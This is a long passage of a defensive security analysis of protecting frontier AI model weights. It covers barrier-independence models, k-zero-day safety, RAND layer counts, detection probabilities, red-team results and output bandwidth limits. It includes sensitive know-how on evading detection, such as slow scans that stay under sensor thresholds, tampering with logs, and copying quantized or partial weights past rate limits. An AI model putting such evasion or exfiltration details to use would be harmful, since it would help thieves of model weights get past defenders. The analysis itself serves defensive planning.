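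Lohn accounts for barriers that fail together by including a dependence factor, f. Each barrier after the first is f times as likely to fail as it would be if independent, so the chance that all of them fail is fⁿ⁻¹pⁿ. With a p of 0.1 and an f of 3, eight barriers all fail about twice in 100,000 attacks. That is about 2,000 times worse than with independence, but the chance still shrinks by 70 per cent with every barrier the defender adds. If a common cause can open all the barriers at once, the chance that they all fail has a minimum that adding barriers cannot lower. Lohn's factor therefore suits barriers that somewhat resemble each other, but would poorly describe eight barriers that accept the same administrator's password.

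For the delay strategy, Lohn pictures a race. The attacker finds and breaks one barrier every a hours. The defender takes d hours on average to discover and repair a broken one, and the more barriers are broken, the more there are for the defender to find. If b barriers are broken at a given moment, their number changes by this amount each hour:

1/a − b/d

At first b is zero and the attacker gains ground. The two terms become equal when b reaches d/a, after which the defender repairs barriers as fast as the attacker breaks them. The defender therefore needs more barriers than this maximum:

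n > d/a

If discovery and repair take 100 hours and each barrier takes 20 hours to break, the number of broken barriers levels off at five, so six barriers are enough to stop the attacker. Lohn also draws the optimistic conclusion that the defender can be five times slower than the attacker and still win.

The same formula shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the breaking time. At one hour per barrier, the defender needs more than 100 barriers, and at six minutes, more than 1,000. The required number grows without limit as the breaking time approaches zero. Lohn's *a* includes the time to find the next barrier as well as to break it, so even an attacker with an exploit for every barrier would need some time. But a defender who relies on that search time assumes that the attacker doesn't already know the network.

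The race also assumes that a repair undoes the attacker's progress. On a real network, an attacker who has moved on from A to C may not care that someone has patched A. Lohn therefore adds a version in which attackers cover their tracks, so that the defender can discover them only while they are working on the current barrier. If the defender discovers such attackers at a constant rate, the chance that an attack goes undiscovered is:

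e^(−rate × total time)

The following results for the five-step attack assume a rate of one discovery per 100 hours of attacker activity, which is again an invented figure. Lohn's formula counts an attack as defeated if the defender discovers it at any time before the end. The last column adds the 48-hour response, so it counts only discoveries made at least 48 hours before the end.

| Barriers that cost nothing | Whole attack (h) | Chance that the defender never discovers it | Chance that it succeeds with a 48-hour response |
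|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| C | 120 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| D | 100 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| C and D | 60 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| A to D | 10 | 0.90 | 1 |

Here the loss of C matters, although it made no difference when the defender could detect the attacker only at the start of each step. The results differ because a sensor that reacts only to logins has no further chance to detect the attacker during the 40 hours that follow, while one that reacts to anything the intruder does makes discovery more likely with every hour of work, even at a barrier early in the attack. With the second kind of sensor, an exploit that removes those hours takes away chances to detect the attacker as well as time to respond.

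In this formula, each barrier multiplies the attacker's chance of staying undiscovered by e^(−rate × its delay). A barrier with no delay has a factor of 1, so it doesn't change that chance. Lohn points out that a higher discovery rate, longer delays and more barriers all have the same effect on the risk, and he advises defenders to increase all three together. This advice follows from his formula because it multiplies the three, but for the same reason, more barriers and better detection can't make up for delays of zero.

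Using average delays causes the largest errors here. Suppose a single barrier takes 1,000 hours to get through but has a 0.1 probability (q) of causing no delay, with the same discovery rate. If the analyst enters the average delay of 900 hours, the attacker's calculated chance of going undiscovered is about one in 8,000. The true chance is slightly more than one in ten, nearly all of it from attacks in which the barrier causes no delay. The longer the delay when the barrier works, the more the average understates the risk.

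### How far Lohn's optimism applies to model weights

Lohn meant his equations to build intuition, not to specify defences. Much of his optimism seems justified for an ordinary company, which faces thousands of attackers of modest skill, most of whom use similar tools. Lohn finds that this similarity helps the defender, because a barrier that stops one attacker will probably stop the next. In his model, this benefit outweighs the harm from similar barriers.

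This is little reassurance to a company that holds frontier weights, because its security may depend on whether a single state operation succeeds. When N is 1, the chance of a breach is the chance that this attacker gets through, so similarity between attackers doesn't matter. A low N helps the defender only if p stays low too, and Lohn expects organisations such as militaries to face few but highly skilled attackers.

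The constant discovery rate is also a strong assumption. Lohn chose it because it fits a case with no reason to think the attacker becomes more or less detectable over time. But an attacker may become harder to notice after learning the network's routines, or easier to notice when copying terabytes of data.

Da, Xu and Xu (2014), in *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*, object more generally that security models often treat their random quantities as independent and assume exponential times between attacks. In their model, attacks on a computer depend on a shared environment, such as the number of neighbouring computers an attacker already controls. When that number is high, attacks can become more frequent and more powerful.

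An attacker's skill can have a similar effect on barriers that share no software. Suppose nine out of ten attackers have a 0.05 chance of bypassing any given barrier, and the tenth has a 0.55 chance. The average q is still 0.1, but the chance that an attacker bypasses all eight barriers is now about one in 1,200 instead of one in 100 million, and almost all of it comes from the skilled tenth. A company could still face this dependence if every barrier came from a different supplier.

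### Counting unknown flaws instead of hours

One response to these difficulties is to count what the attacker needs instead of estimating times. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed k-zero-day safety, which counts the unknown vulnerabilities an attacker would have to exploit to reach a target. They were responding to a widespread view that the risk from unknown flaws can't be measured because software flaws are less predictable than hardware faults. Their measure doesn't require estimating how likely a particular flaw is.

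*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) begins with the example of a small network. An attacker on the internet wants full control of an inner machine, which a firewall protects from outside connections. An outer machine runs a web server, and both machines run SSH, a program for logging in remotely. None of the software has a known flaw, so a vulnerability scanner would find nothing wrong.

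If anyone on the internet can connect to SSH on the outer machine, the attacker needs only one unknown flaw, because the same SSH exploit opens the outer machine and then the inner one. If the administrator lets only certain addresses connect to SSH on the outer machine, the attacker needs a second flaw, either to get around that restriction or to break in through the web server, so k rises from 1 to 2. A timeline might assign each SSH login its own delay and add the two, even though a single exploit removes both.

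The analyst maps every sequence of exploits that leads to the target and counts the distinct flaws in each. The smallest count is k. Two exploits count as one if they use the same flaw, or if success with the first makes the second trivial because nothing isolates the service from the rest of the machine. Because k is the minimum across all sequences, it accounts for the attacker's choice of route, whereas a timeline covers only the path the analyst has chosen.

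In the invented five-step example, k is 4 if A, B, C and D each run different software and there is no shorter route. If C and D share a platform, k is 3. Wang and colleagues treat the results of insider attacks and user mistakes as conditions that already hold when the attack starts. An attacker with a researcher's account that gives access to everything up to the research cluster therefore needs only one flaw, to get into the weight store, and a custodian needs none. The count doesn't reveal these starting points, so the analyst has to think of them.

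The measure also shows when varying the software doesn't help. In the SSH network with restricted access, k would stay at 2 if the administrator installed a different remote-login program on one of the machines, because the attacker could still combine a flaw in the web server with one in the program on the inner machine.

Wang and colleagues use k to rank one network design against another. They say that the chance of having all the necessary flaws falls exponentially with k if flaws occur independently, but the measure doesn't depend on that assumption. A k of 3 is better than a k of 2, but k doesn't show whether either design would stop a state that keeps a stock of exploits. It also counts every unknown flaw equally, whether the flaw is in an old router or in hardware with a formally verified design. It leaves out time and detection, so a defender with excellent sensors gets the same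 k as one whose sensors never work, unless the analyst includes detection in the definition of the target.

Finding k exactly is also difficult. Wang and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network. Checking whether a network reaches some small fixed k is much easier, and may be all that a company needs. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add that the method assumes a complete attack graph, a map of all the ways an attacker could move through the network. If the map leaves out a route that needs only one flaw, the calculated k will be too high.

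### Two, four and eight layers

According to RAND's 2024 report on model weights, a system should have two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would remain secure even if every other layer were completely undermined.

RAND bases the number of layers on the attackers' supply of exploits. Two layers should withstand an attacker who occasionally has a zero-day or a new technique. Four are for attackers with many zero-days, and eight for those who can quickly produce zero-days and unexpected solutions. This reasoning explains why the number should rise, but not why SL5 needs eight layers instead of six or twelve. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could significantly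 hinder an OC5 operation.

Testers examine each layer separately, and RAND counts a failure in any one as a failure of the whole system's security. The rule applies even if a company has seven other layers, because the design assumes that the attacker will find ways through several layers.

Eight layers of defense against hackers may do nothing to stop a burglar or a bribed employee. RAND states that extra investment against one category of attack, such as running unauthorized code, breaking in physically or recruiting people, "does not compensate for gaps" in another. Each category can provide a separate route to the weights. RAND also says that an additional, less secure copy of the weights makes the protection of the main copy irrelevant.

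If an attacker has a one in 100 million chance of getting through eight software layers and a 5 per cent chance of recruiting a custodian, the chance that at least one route works is about 5 per cent. Doubling the number of software layers would leave it at about 5 per cent. Recruiting someone may be much easier than that at a company with ordinary security. RAND's rough averages of expert opinion put the chance of succeeding with bribes or willing cooperation against an arbitrary target at more than 80 per cent for an OC5 attacker and 60 to 80 per cent for OC3 and OC4 attackers.

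An attacker has to pass every layer on a route, so adding a layer can help the defender, but adding one to the strongest route gains almost nothing because the attacker can take another. A company that reports eight layers should say which categories of attack each one covers, since an encrypted link and a firewall are two layers against an outsider but none against a custodian who works behind both.

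### What would show that the layers are independent?

RAND's separate tests are a good start. If a layer still stops testers after they switch off or bypass all the others, it doesn't depend on the others to work. But these tests can miss a shared weakness. Eight layers could each pass alone and still be defeated by the same flaw in a code library if none of the testers knew about it.

Testing can't establish very small probabilities either. If 300 independent attempts produce no event that opens all the layers, a company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of such an event is below about 1 per cent per attempt. To support a figure of one in 100 million, it would need about 300 million attempts without one. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers who resemble the testers.

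A company can learn more by looking directly for common causes. For every pair of layers, it can list the software, suppliers, administrators, cryptographic keys and update channels that both depend on. Wang and colleagues' method requires a similar comparison, because the analyst has to decide whether the two exploits in each pair could use the same flaw. Any shared dependency is a possible common cause, and the company can replace it, isolate it or stop counting the two layers separately. An empty list is weaker evidence, because the layers may share a dependency that nobody has found.

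The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies mainly on different suppliers to keep barriers independent. Traffic between facilities must pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, in line with a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency. An attacker who can exploit a flaw in one device should then still have to defeat the other. This removes one common cause of failure, but the two devices may contain the same chip or code library, and the same engineer may configure both. The draft calls for a diverse supply base only "where feasible", and it leaves open whether long-distance links can be secure against a state even with several approved encryption devices in series.

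The draft also includes a physical limit on how much data can leave the area where the weights are kept. This limit is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other security measures fail, which is close to RAND's definition of an independent layer. An attacker with an exploit for every program in the building would still have to send the weights through the same limited connection, unless they could carry them out by hand or get someone to change the hardware.

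## What is the probability of interruption worth when detection probabilities are unknown?

The numbers in the five-step example are all invented, including the 0.3 chance of detection at each step. A company could roughly estimate its real delays by testing, but its real chance of detection is much harder to find out, and the probability of interruption depends heavily on it.

With the original times, detection is timely at four steps. If p is the detection probability at each of them, then:

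P(I) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

| Detection probability at each step (invented) | P(I) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 |

Errors in p matter most when detection is poor. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.1 adds 16 percentage points to the probability of interruption, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only two. Small errors in the times don't change the result here, so an analyst's effort is better spent estimating p than timing every barrier to the hour.

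### Why inserting the average gives too high a result

Suppose the analyst doesn't know p but considers 0.05 and 0.55 equally likely. The probability of interruption is 0.19 if p is 0.05 and 0.96 if p is 0.55, so its expected value is 0.57. If the analyst instead inserted the average p, 0.3, the result would be 0.76 as before, which overstates the expected value.

The high value of p raises the result 20 points above 0.76, and the low value lowers it by 57 points. Better sensors can't make up for the loss from worse ones, because a defender who already catches about three in four attackers has only the remaining quarter left to catch.

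Following the attack step by step gives the same answer. The chance of detection at A is 0.3. If A misses the attacker, the sensors are more likely to be the poor ones, with p = 0.05, so the chance at B is 0.21. After further misses, it falls to 0.14 at C and 0.10 at D.

This happens only because the same unknown value applies at every step. If the analyst were equally unsure about each sensor, but a poor sensor at A gave no reason to expect a poor one at B, the expected result would again be 0.76. In practice the four values are probably correlated, because the same security team watches all four sensors, often using products from one supplier, and the same attacker has to get past them all.

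*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on automated security checks, proves a general version of this for repeated attempts at a task of unknown difficulty. Using the average chance of success in the calculation never understates the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and usually overstates it. The result applies to a series of sensors because each sensor is another attempt to detect the same attacker.

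The size of the error depends on what the analyst believes about p. All the beliefs in this table have an average of 0.3:

| Belief about p (invented) | P(I) with 4 timely steps | P(I) with 20 timely steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| Any value from 0 to 0.6, equally likely | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 or 0.55, equally likely | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0 with a chance of 0.3, otherwise 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
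| 0 with a chance of 0.7, otherwise 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the last two rows, the sensors can't detect some attackers at all, such as one whose valid login raises no alarm. Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help against these attackers, so the probability of interruption can't exceed 0.70 in one row and 0.30 in the other.

Test results may not show which row applies. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes two cases in which the average chance of success and the correlation between any two attempts are both 0.1. In one case, success becomes certain after enough attempts, while in the other its probability never exceeds 0.53. The paper also proves that no fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish a chance of zero from a sufficiently small one.

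### Why the true value is hard to measure

At a physical site, testers can climb a fence repeatedly to measure how often a sensor detects them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least nine climbs in ten, they need 29 detections in 29 climbs. If the true rate were 0.9 or lower, 29 detections in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. With one miss, the testers need 46 climbs in total, and with two, they need 61. The result applies only to people who climb as the testers did, not to someone who digs a tunnel.

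A company can test its network in the same way. Suppose its testers carry out 20 attacks and the security team detects six. The observed detection rate is 0.3, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.54. If every step of the invented example had the same detection rate, the probability of interruption could range from 0.40 to 0.96.

More tests would narrow this range, but a state may use methods no tester has seen. It can also buy the same commercial sensors as the company and practise on them, changing its methods until no alarm goes off. A sensor that detects 90 per cent of the testers' attacks might detect almost none of the attacks by a state that has practised on it.

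The security team must also recognise true alarms as real. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* has a numerical example about automated checking that also applies here. Suppose one in 100 events is part of an attack, and a sensor flags 90 per cent of those events and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Only 48 per cent of the flagged events belong to an attack. If only one event in a million is part of an attack, the share of flagged events that belong to one falls to about one in 11,000. An analyst who has closed thousands of false alerts may close the true one as well. If analysts in the five-step example recognised only half of the true alerts, the probability of interruption would fall from 0.76 to 0.48.

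Sensors that appear separate may read the same logs, which an intruder may be able to alter. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who clear system logs and hide their changes to files. Suppose an attacker who gets past A unnoticed can stop a log that the sensors at B, C and D all use. The probability of interruption is then 0.30, the chance of detection at A alone. Mandiant advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately and to raise an alarm if a log stops unexpectedly. With such an alarm, stopping the log gives the defender another chance to detect the attacker.

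### What detection tests have found

In *Cyber Threat Modeling And Validation* (2019), Sandia researchers Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues measured the probability of detecting one small part of an attack by repeating it on a virtual network. They simulated a power company's control network with 24 remote terminal units, which are field devices operated from the control centre. An attacker who controls an engineer's workstation scans these units with the program Nmap to find the four that are vulnerable. Eight others are closed and answer a probe with a reset message, and firewalls protect the remaining twelve. The defender uses Snort, a network sensor that raises an alert when it sees at least five resets within 60 seconds.

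The virtual network allowed the team to run the same scan 1,000 times and compare the detection probability over time with a mathematical model's predictions. The team concluded that such tests can increase confidence in a model, but this test covered one scanner and one sensor on one small network. A later presentation of the study, *Cyber Threat Modeling & Validation* (Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), leaves comparison with a real network to future work.

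The attacker also has a lot of control over the detection probability in this experiment, because a slower scan is harder to detect. Snort's rule triggers on five resets in a minute. A scan that sends one probe every 20 seconds would never trigger it, and would still probe all 24 units in about eight minutes. The defender could make the sensor more sensitive, but it would raise more false alarms.

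In *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*, a second group at Sandia (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) modelled a whole attack using tests of commercial products. MITRE, an American research organisation, had imitated the methods of APT3, a known hacking group, to see which steps 12 vendors' products would detect. The Sandia group used the share of vendors that detected a technique as that technique's detection probability. They put these probabilities into a game model of a nine-step attack that begins with an email and ends with control of a power grid's remote terminal units.

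The model has three defenders. The least capable acts only when a product finds a known sign of an attack, such as a file already identified as malicious. The second also acts on specific alerts, and the third on vague ones that take more skill to interpret. For one of the two versions of the attack, the results were:

| What the defender acts on | Highest detection probability at any step | Attacks that succeed unimpeded |
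|---|---|---|
| Known signs only | 0.17 | About 80% |
| Known signs and specific alerts | 0.75 | About 10% |
| Known signs, specific alerts and general alerts | 0.75 | About 6% |

All three defenders have the same products, so their results differ only because of which alerts they can use. Against the other version of the attack, even the most capable defender let about 20 per cent through, although it was better at detecting the attacker in the final state. Outkin and colleagues conclude that one strong sensor can't make up for weak ones elsewhere.

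Their results are probably too favourable to the defender. MITRE imitated a group whose methods were already public, and the model assumes that a defender can act as soon as the attack is detected. The model also averages detection across products. If seven of 12 products detect a technique, it uses a detection probability of 0.58, but a company that owns one of the products will either detect the technique or miss it. Suppose six products detected every step of an attack and six detected none. The model would use 0.5 at each step and calculate a 94 per cent chance of detection over four steps, although a company that picked one product at random would have only a 50 per cent chance.

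The attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 6 per cent chance of succeeding unimpeded and the defender learns nothing from the failures, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

### What happened when CISA attacked real networks

A red team attacks an organisation with its permission to test its defences. In early 2023, a red team from CISA began an exercise called SILENTSHIELD, imitating a state attacker at a large US federal agency without warning the agency's security staff. The exercise lasted about eight months, and the red team spent the last three helping the agency improve its defences. According to SecurityWeek, the security staff had still not noticed the intrusion when CISA told them about it after five months.

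CISA's team had given the agency several chances to detect it. The team left the system logs intact and, after reaching its main goals, used a wider range of tools to attract attention. A bug in one of the team's programs also caused 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, which the agency's tools did not identify as unusual.

Other exercises show how much the result depends on the defender. CISA (2023) describes an organisation with mature security that noticed nothing, even when the red team tried to provoke a response. According to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), CISA published the results of two simultaneous exercises that used nearly identical methods in August 2026. A water utility did better than an organisation in the government services sector. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini,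 2026) describes how one security team isolated the affected machines within minutes, while the other organisation learned of the breach only from CISA. The red team eventually took full control of both networks.

eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the slower organisation did receive alerts but largely let the attack continue. Its sensors had worked, but its staff had not acted on what they reported. An analyst who took a detection probability from the sensors alone would have missed this failure.

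In one of these four exercises, the defenders responded quickly. The four aren't a random sample, and CISA may choose to publish the exercises with the most useful lessons. Even if they were random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of quick responses would run from 1 to 81 per cent. A company would need 12 years to get 29 results if it ran exercises as long as SILENTSHIELD's first five months one after another, and the network and the attackers' methods would both have changed by then.

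### How long intruders remain undiscovered

Data from real intrusions don't depend on imitating an attacker. Mandiant reports that the intrusions it investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in the other 14 per cent.

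These times can give a rough probability of interruption for the invented five-step attack, in which an alarm is timely only during the first 112 hours. If discovery is equally likely in every hour, and half of all intrusions remain undiscovered after a median time M, then:

chance of discovery within 112 hours = 1 − 2^(−112/M)

This chance is 21 per cent with a median of 14 days (336 hours) and less than 3 per cent with the espionage median of 122 days. Both are far below the 76 per cent that results from the invented detection probability of 0.3 per step.

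Neither figure is a good estimate for an AI company. Spies who plan to stay for months may move more quietly than a thief who wants to copy the weights within a week, and a company with frontier weights may have better sensors than the average victim. If the data leave out half of all espionage intrusions because nobody discovered them, the chance of discovery within 112 hours is only about 1 per cent.

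A model from CNA, an American research organisation, appears to favour the defender more. Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, assume that an intruder has to escape every defensive tool at every time step. If tool i has a detection probability of pᵢ, and w measures how hard the intruder's weapon is to detect, the chance that all n tools miss it in one time step is:

r = (1 − p₁/w) × (1 − p₂/w) × … × (1 − pₙ/w)

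The intruder then survives r/(1 − r) steps on average. An intruder who faces one check per working day, with 220 working days a year, must survive an average of 440 checks to last two years, which requires an r of 0.99773. The defender would detect such an intruder 227 times in 100,000 checks. Spey and Rogozinski conclude that an intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting intruders.

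The model's predicted distribution of durations fitted more than 1,200 intrusions in a public database well, with an R² (a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match) between 0.79 and 0.95. But the model was fitted separately to intrusions recorded in days, weeks, months and years. The best fit for days implies a 25 per cent chance of discovery per day, while the best fit for years implies about 31 per cent per year. At 25 per cent per day, only about two intrusions in 10,000 would last a month, yet the database contains 266 whose durations are given in years. Some intruders therefore seem far easier to discover than others.

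The model also includes the chance that a tool can't detect a particular weapon at all, but it redraws the outcome independently at each step. A tool that can't recognise a piece of malware one day probably can't the next. Suppose a tool has a 10 per cent chance of being able to detect a weapon and, if it can, detects it on half of all days. The average detection probability is 0.05 per day. Applying that average independently each day gives a 99 per cent chance of detection within 100 days, but the true chance is 10 per cent.

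An intruder who wants model weights also doesn't need to stay for two years. One with a 10 per cent chance of being detected at each daily check would survive only nine checks on average, but would have a 59 per cent chance of escaping the first five. In the invented example, detection is timely for 112 hours, or roughly five daily checks, so a quick theft takes much less skill at hiding than a long stay.

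### How much can faster detection help?

A defender who detects every attack immediately can still respond too late. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* calculates this limit for a simple race. Harm arrives at a constant rate a, so the chance that it hasn't happened by time t is e^(−at). The defender detects the attack at a constant rate g, independently of the harm, and then needs a fixed time m to stop it. The defender prevents the harm only if it has still not happened at time t + m, where t is the time of detection. Adding up over all possible detection times gives:

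P(prevent) = ∫₀^∞ g e^(−gt) × e^(−a(t + m)) dt = g/(a + g) × e^(−am)

The first factor, g/(a + g), is the chance that detection comes before harm. The second is the chance that harm stays away for the further time m. As detection gets faster, g grows and the first factor approaches 1, but the second doesn't change. Even with instant detection, the chance of preventing harm is therefore at most:

e^(−am)

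In the paper's numerical example, harm occurs at a rate of 0.02 per second, detection occurs at 0.1 per second, and stopping the attack takes 30 seconds, so the defender prevents harm 46 per cent of the time. Instant detection would raise this only to 55 per cent, while an instant response with the original detection rate would raise it to 83 per cent.

In an attack on model weights, harm occurs when the attacker finishes copying them. The next table applies the limit to the invented attack at its original speed and at the three faster speeds considered earlier for an AI attacker. It takes the total duration at each speed as the average time to harm.

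| Average time to harm (h, invented) | Limit with a 48-hour response | Limit with a 24-hour response | Limit with a 4-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 85 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 47.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Better sensors can't raise the chance of prevention above 0.36 against the fastest attacker if the response takes 48 hours. If the response takes 4 hours, the limit is above 0.9 at every attacker speed, so sensor quality matters much more.

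These limits depend on the assumption that harm arrives at a constant rate, which means that a few attacks finish almost at once and others take very long. If every attack took exactly 160 hours, instant detection would always leave enough time for a 48-hour response. But even without this assumption, the probability of interruption can't exceed the probability that the attack takes longer than the response. If one attack in ten takes less than 48 hours because the attacker has an exploit or an accomplice, the probability of interruption can't exceed 0.9, however good the sensors are.

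### What an analyst can still calculate

An analyst who doesn't know how the sensors depend on each other can still calculate limits on the probability of interruption. If every timely alarm leads to a successful response, the probability is at least the detection probability of the best timely sensor and at most the sum of the detection probabilities of all the timely sensors. If each of the four sensors has a detection probability of 0.05, the probability of interruption is between 0.05 and 0.20. If each has a detection probability of 0.3, it is between 0.3 and 1. The upper limit is therefore useful mainly for showing that a defence is inadequate.

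The calculation also works backwards. Instead of guessing the detection probability, the analyst can choose a target for the probability of interruption and work out what each timely sensor must achieve. For a target G and k independent sensors with the same detection probability, the required value is:

p = 1 − (1 − G)^(1/k)

| Target P(I) | 4 timely steps | 3 timely steps | 2 timely steps | 1 timely step |
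|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A company can use this table without knowing the true detection probability. If it aims for a 0.9 probability of interruption with four timely steps, it can ask whether a detection probability of 0.44 at each step is believable for the attacker it has in mind. After SILENTSHIELD, the federal agency would have struggled to argue that it was. If an exploit leaves only two timely steps, the required detection probability rises to 0.68 at each step, and it is higher still if the sensors tend to miss the same attackers.

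It also helps to separate chance from ignorance. In *Capturing the uncertainty in adversary attack simulations* (2008), Darby, Berry and Brooks of Sandia treat variation in detection and delay as random for an attacker with given resources. The analyst doesn't know which resources the attacker will bring, including equipment, training and knowledge of the security system. They represent the random variation with probability distributions and calculate the probability of interruption by repeated sampling.

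In the five-step example, chance determines whether a sensor with a detection probability of 0.3 catches a particular attacker. Not knowing whether the true probability is 0.05 or 0.55 is a separate kind of uncertainty, which tests can reduce. Darby and colleagues note that most evaluations had assumed an attacker with very high resources, which made their results pessimistic. This objection is reasonable for many sites, but the SL5 draft does plan for an attacker with very high resources.

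Tests are expensive, so a company should start with the step where ignorance affects the result most. Outkin and colleagues suggest using their model in this way to decide which data to collect. For the timeline, the analyst can vary one detection probability across its plausible range while holding the others at 0.3:

| Step | Plausible detection probability (invented) | Resulting P(I) |
|---|---|---|
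| A: internet-facing service | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| B: staff identity system | 0 to 0.6 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| C: research cluster | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| D: weight store | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.69 to 0.83 |
| E: copying the weights out | 0 to 1 | 0.76 |

The company knows least about E, but an alarm there comes too late to matter, so it should test B first. The probability of interruption would be 0.46 if the detection probabilities of all the timely sensors were at the bottom of their ranges, and 0.92 if they were all at the top. If tests showed that B's detection probability was 0.3, this range would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.86.

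## Which delays survive an exploit, a stolen account or an insider?

A delay survives if an attacker would still face it after learning everything about the network and getting permission to use all of it. Most of the delays in the invented five-step example fail this test. An outsider needs the 60 hours at the weight store to find a way in, but a custodian already has access. The copying delay survives, because even a custodian with every password has to wait while the data pass through the cable.

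### Time that knowledge and permission can't save

A single theft can remove even a very long delay. Guessing a 256-bit encryption key would take longer than any attacker could wait, but an attacker who steals the key can decrypt the file at once.

A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, and neither does a waiting period that no single person or program can shorten.

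| Source of the delay | Exploit | Stolen account | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through unfamiliar software | Removes it | Often removes it | Often removes it |
| Guessing an encryption key | Removes it if the flaw exposes the key | Removes it if the account can use the key | Removes it if the insider can use the key |
| Waiting period enforced by software | Removes it if the flaw is in that software | Leaves it, unless the account can change the rule | Leaves it, unless the insider can change the rule |
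| Output limit enforced by hardware | Leaves it, unless the hardware has a flaw | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless the insider can alter the hardware or carry the data out |

### How long a terabyte takes to copy

An output limit caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The shortest possible copying time is then:

copying time = size in bits ÷ output limit in bits per second

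One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A gigabit (Gbit) is a billion bits and a megabit (Mbit) a million.

| Output limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Longer than a 48-hour response? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | No |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | No |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | No |
| 46 Mbit/s | 48.3 hours | Barely |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | Yes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | Yes |

If the weights in the invented example take up one terabyte, the 10 hours at step E correspond to a connection of about 222 Mbit/s. Limiting the connection to 4.4 Mbit/s would lengthen step E to 500 hours. The next table shows the effect on the attackers from earlier sections, with the other inputs unchanged.

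| Attacker (invented numbers) | P(I) if E takes 10 h | P(I) if E takes 500 h |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a bypass | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Outsider with an exploit for D | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Outsider with exploits that remove all delay at A to D | 0 | 0.83 |
| Thief with a researcher's account, whose logins nobody notices | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Custodian who starts at E | 0 | 0.30 |

With the limit in place, the delays at A to D no longer affect the result. Every alarm leaves the defender at least 500 hours, so an exploit that only saves time doesn't help the attacker. But the custodian still succeeds in 70 per cent of attacks, because the extra time helps only if the defender notices the copying.

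Slow copying gives the defender longer to notice. An alarm is now timely during the first 452 hours of copying, and a continuous sensor could raise one at any point. But this may still not be enough, because at the discovery rate implied by Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, the chance of a timely discovery is only about 10 per cent. Raising that chance to 50 per cent would require the copying to last 124 days, which means a transfer limit of about 0.75 Mbit/s.

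The sensor also has to keep working while the attacker controls the systems around it. For SL4, RAND recommends sending logs over one-way links to a separate network, so an intruder can't edit them. It also recommends an alert for any communication that doesn't match a small set of well-understood uses.

### Smaller copies, extra channels and slow leaks

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models still work decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. If the original weights take 16 bits each, the rounded copy is a quarter of the size. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND thinks stealing some of them, perhaps a quarter of the weights, might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's size in memory.

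| What the thief copies | Size (GB) | Time at 4.4 Mbit/s (h) | Limit needed to outlast a 48-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights at full precision | 1,000 | 500 | 46 Mbit/s |
| All the weights at 4 bits | 250 | 125 | 12 Mbit/s |
| A tenth of the original size, RAND's assumption | 100 | 50 | 4.6 Mbit/s |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 62.5 | 31 | 2.9 Mbit/s |

In the last row, the response to the custodian comes 17 hours too late and the probability of interruption is zero again. In the row above, the defender has to raise the alarm within the first two hours.

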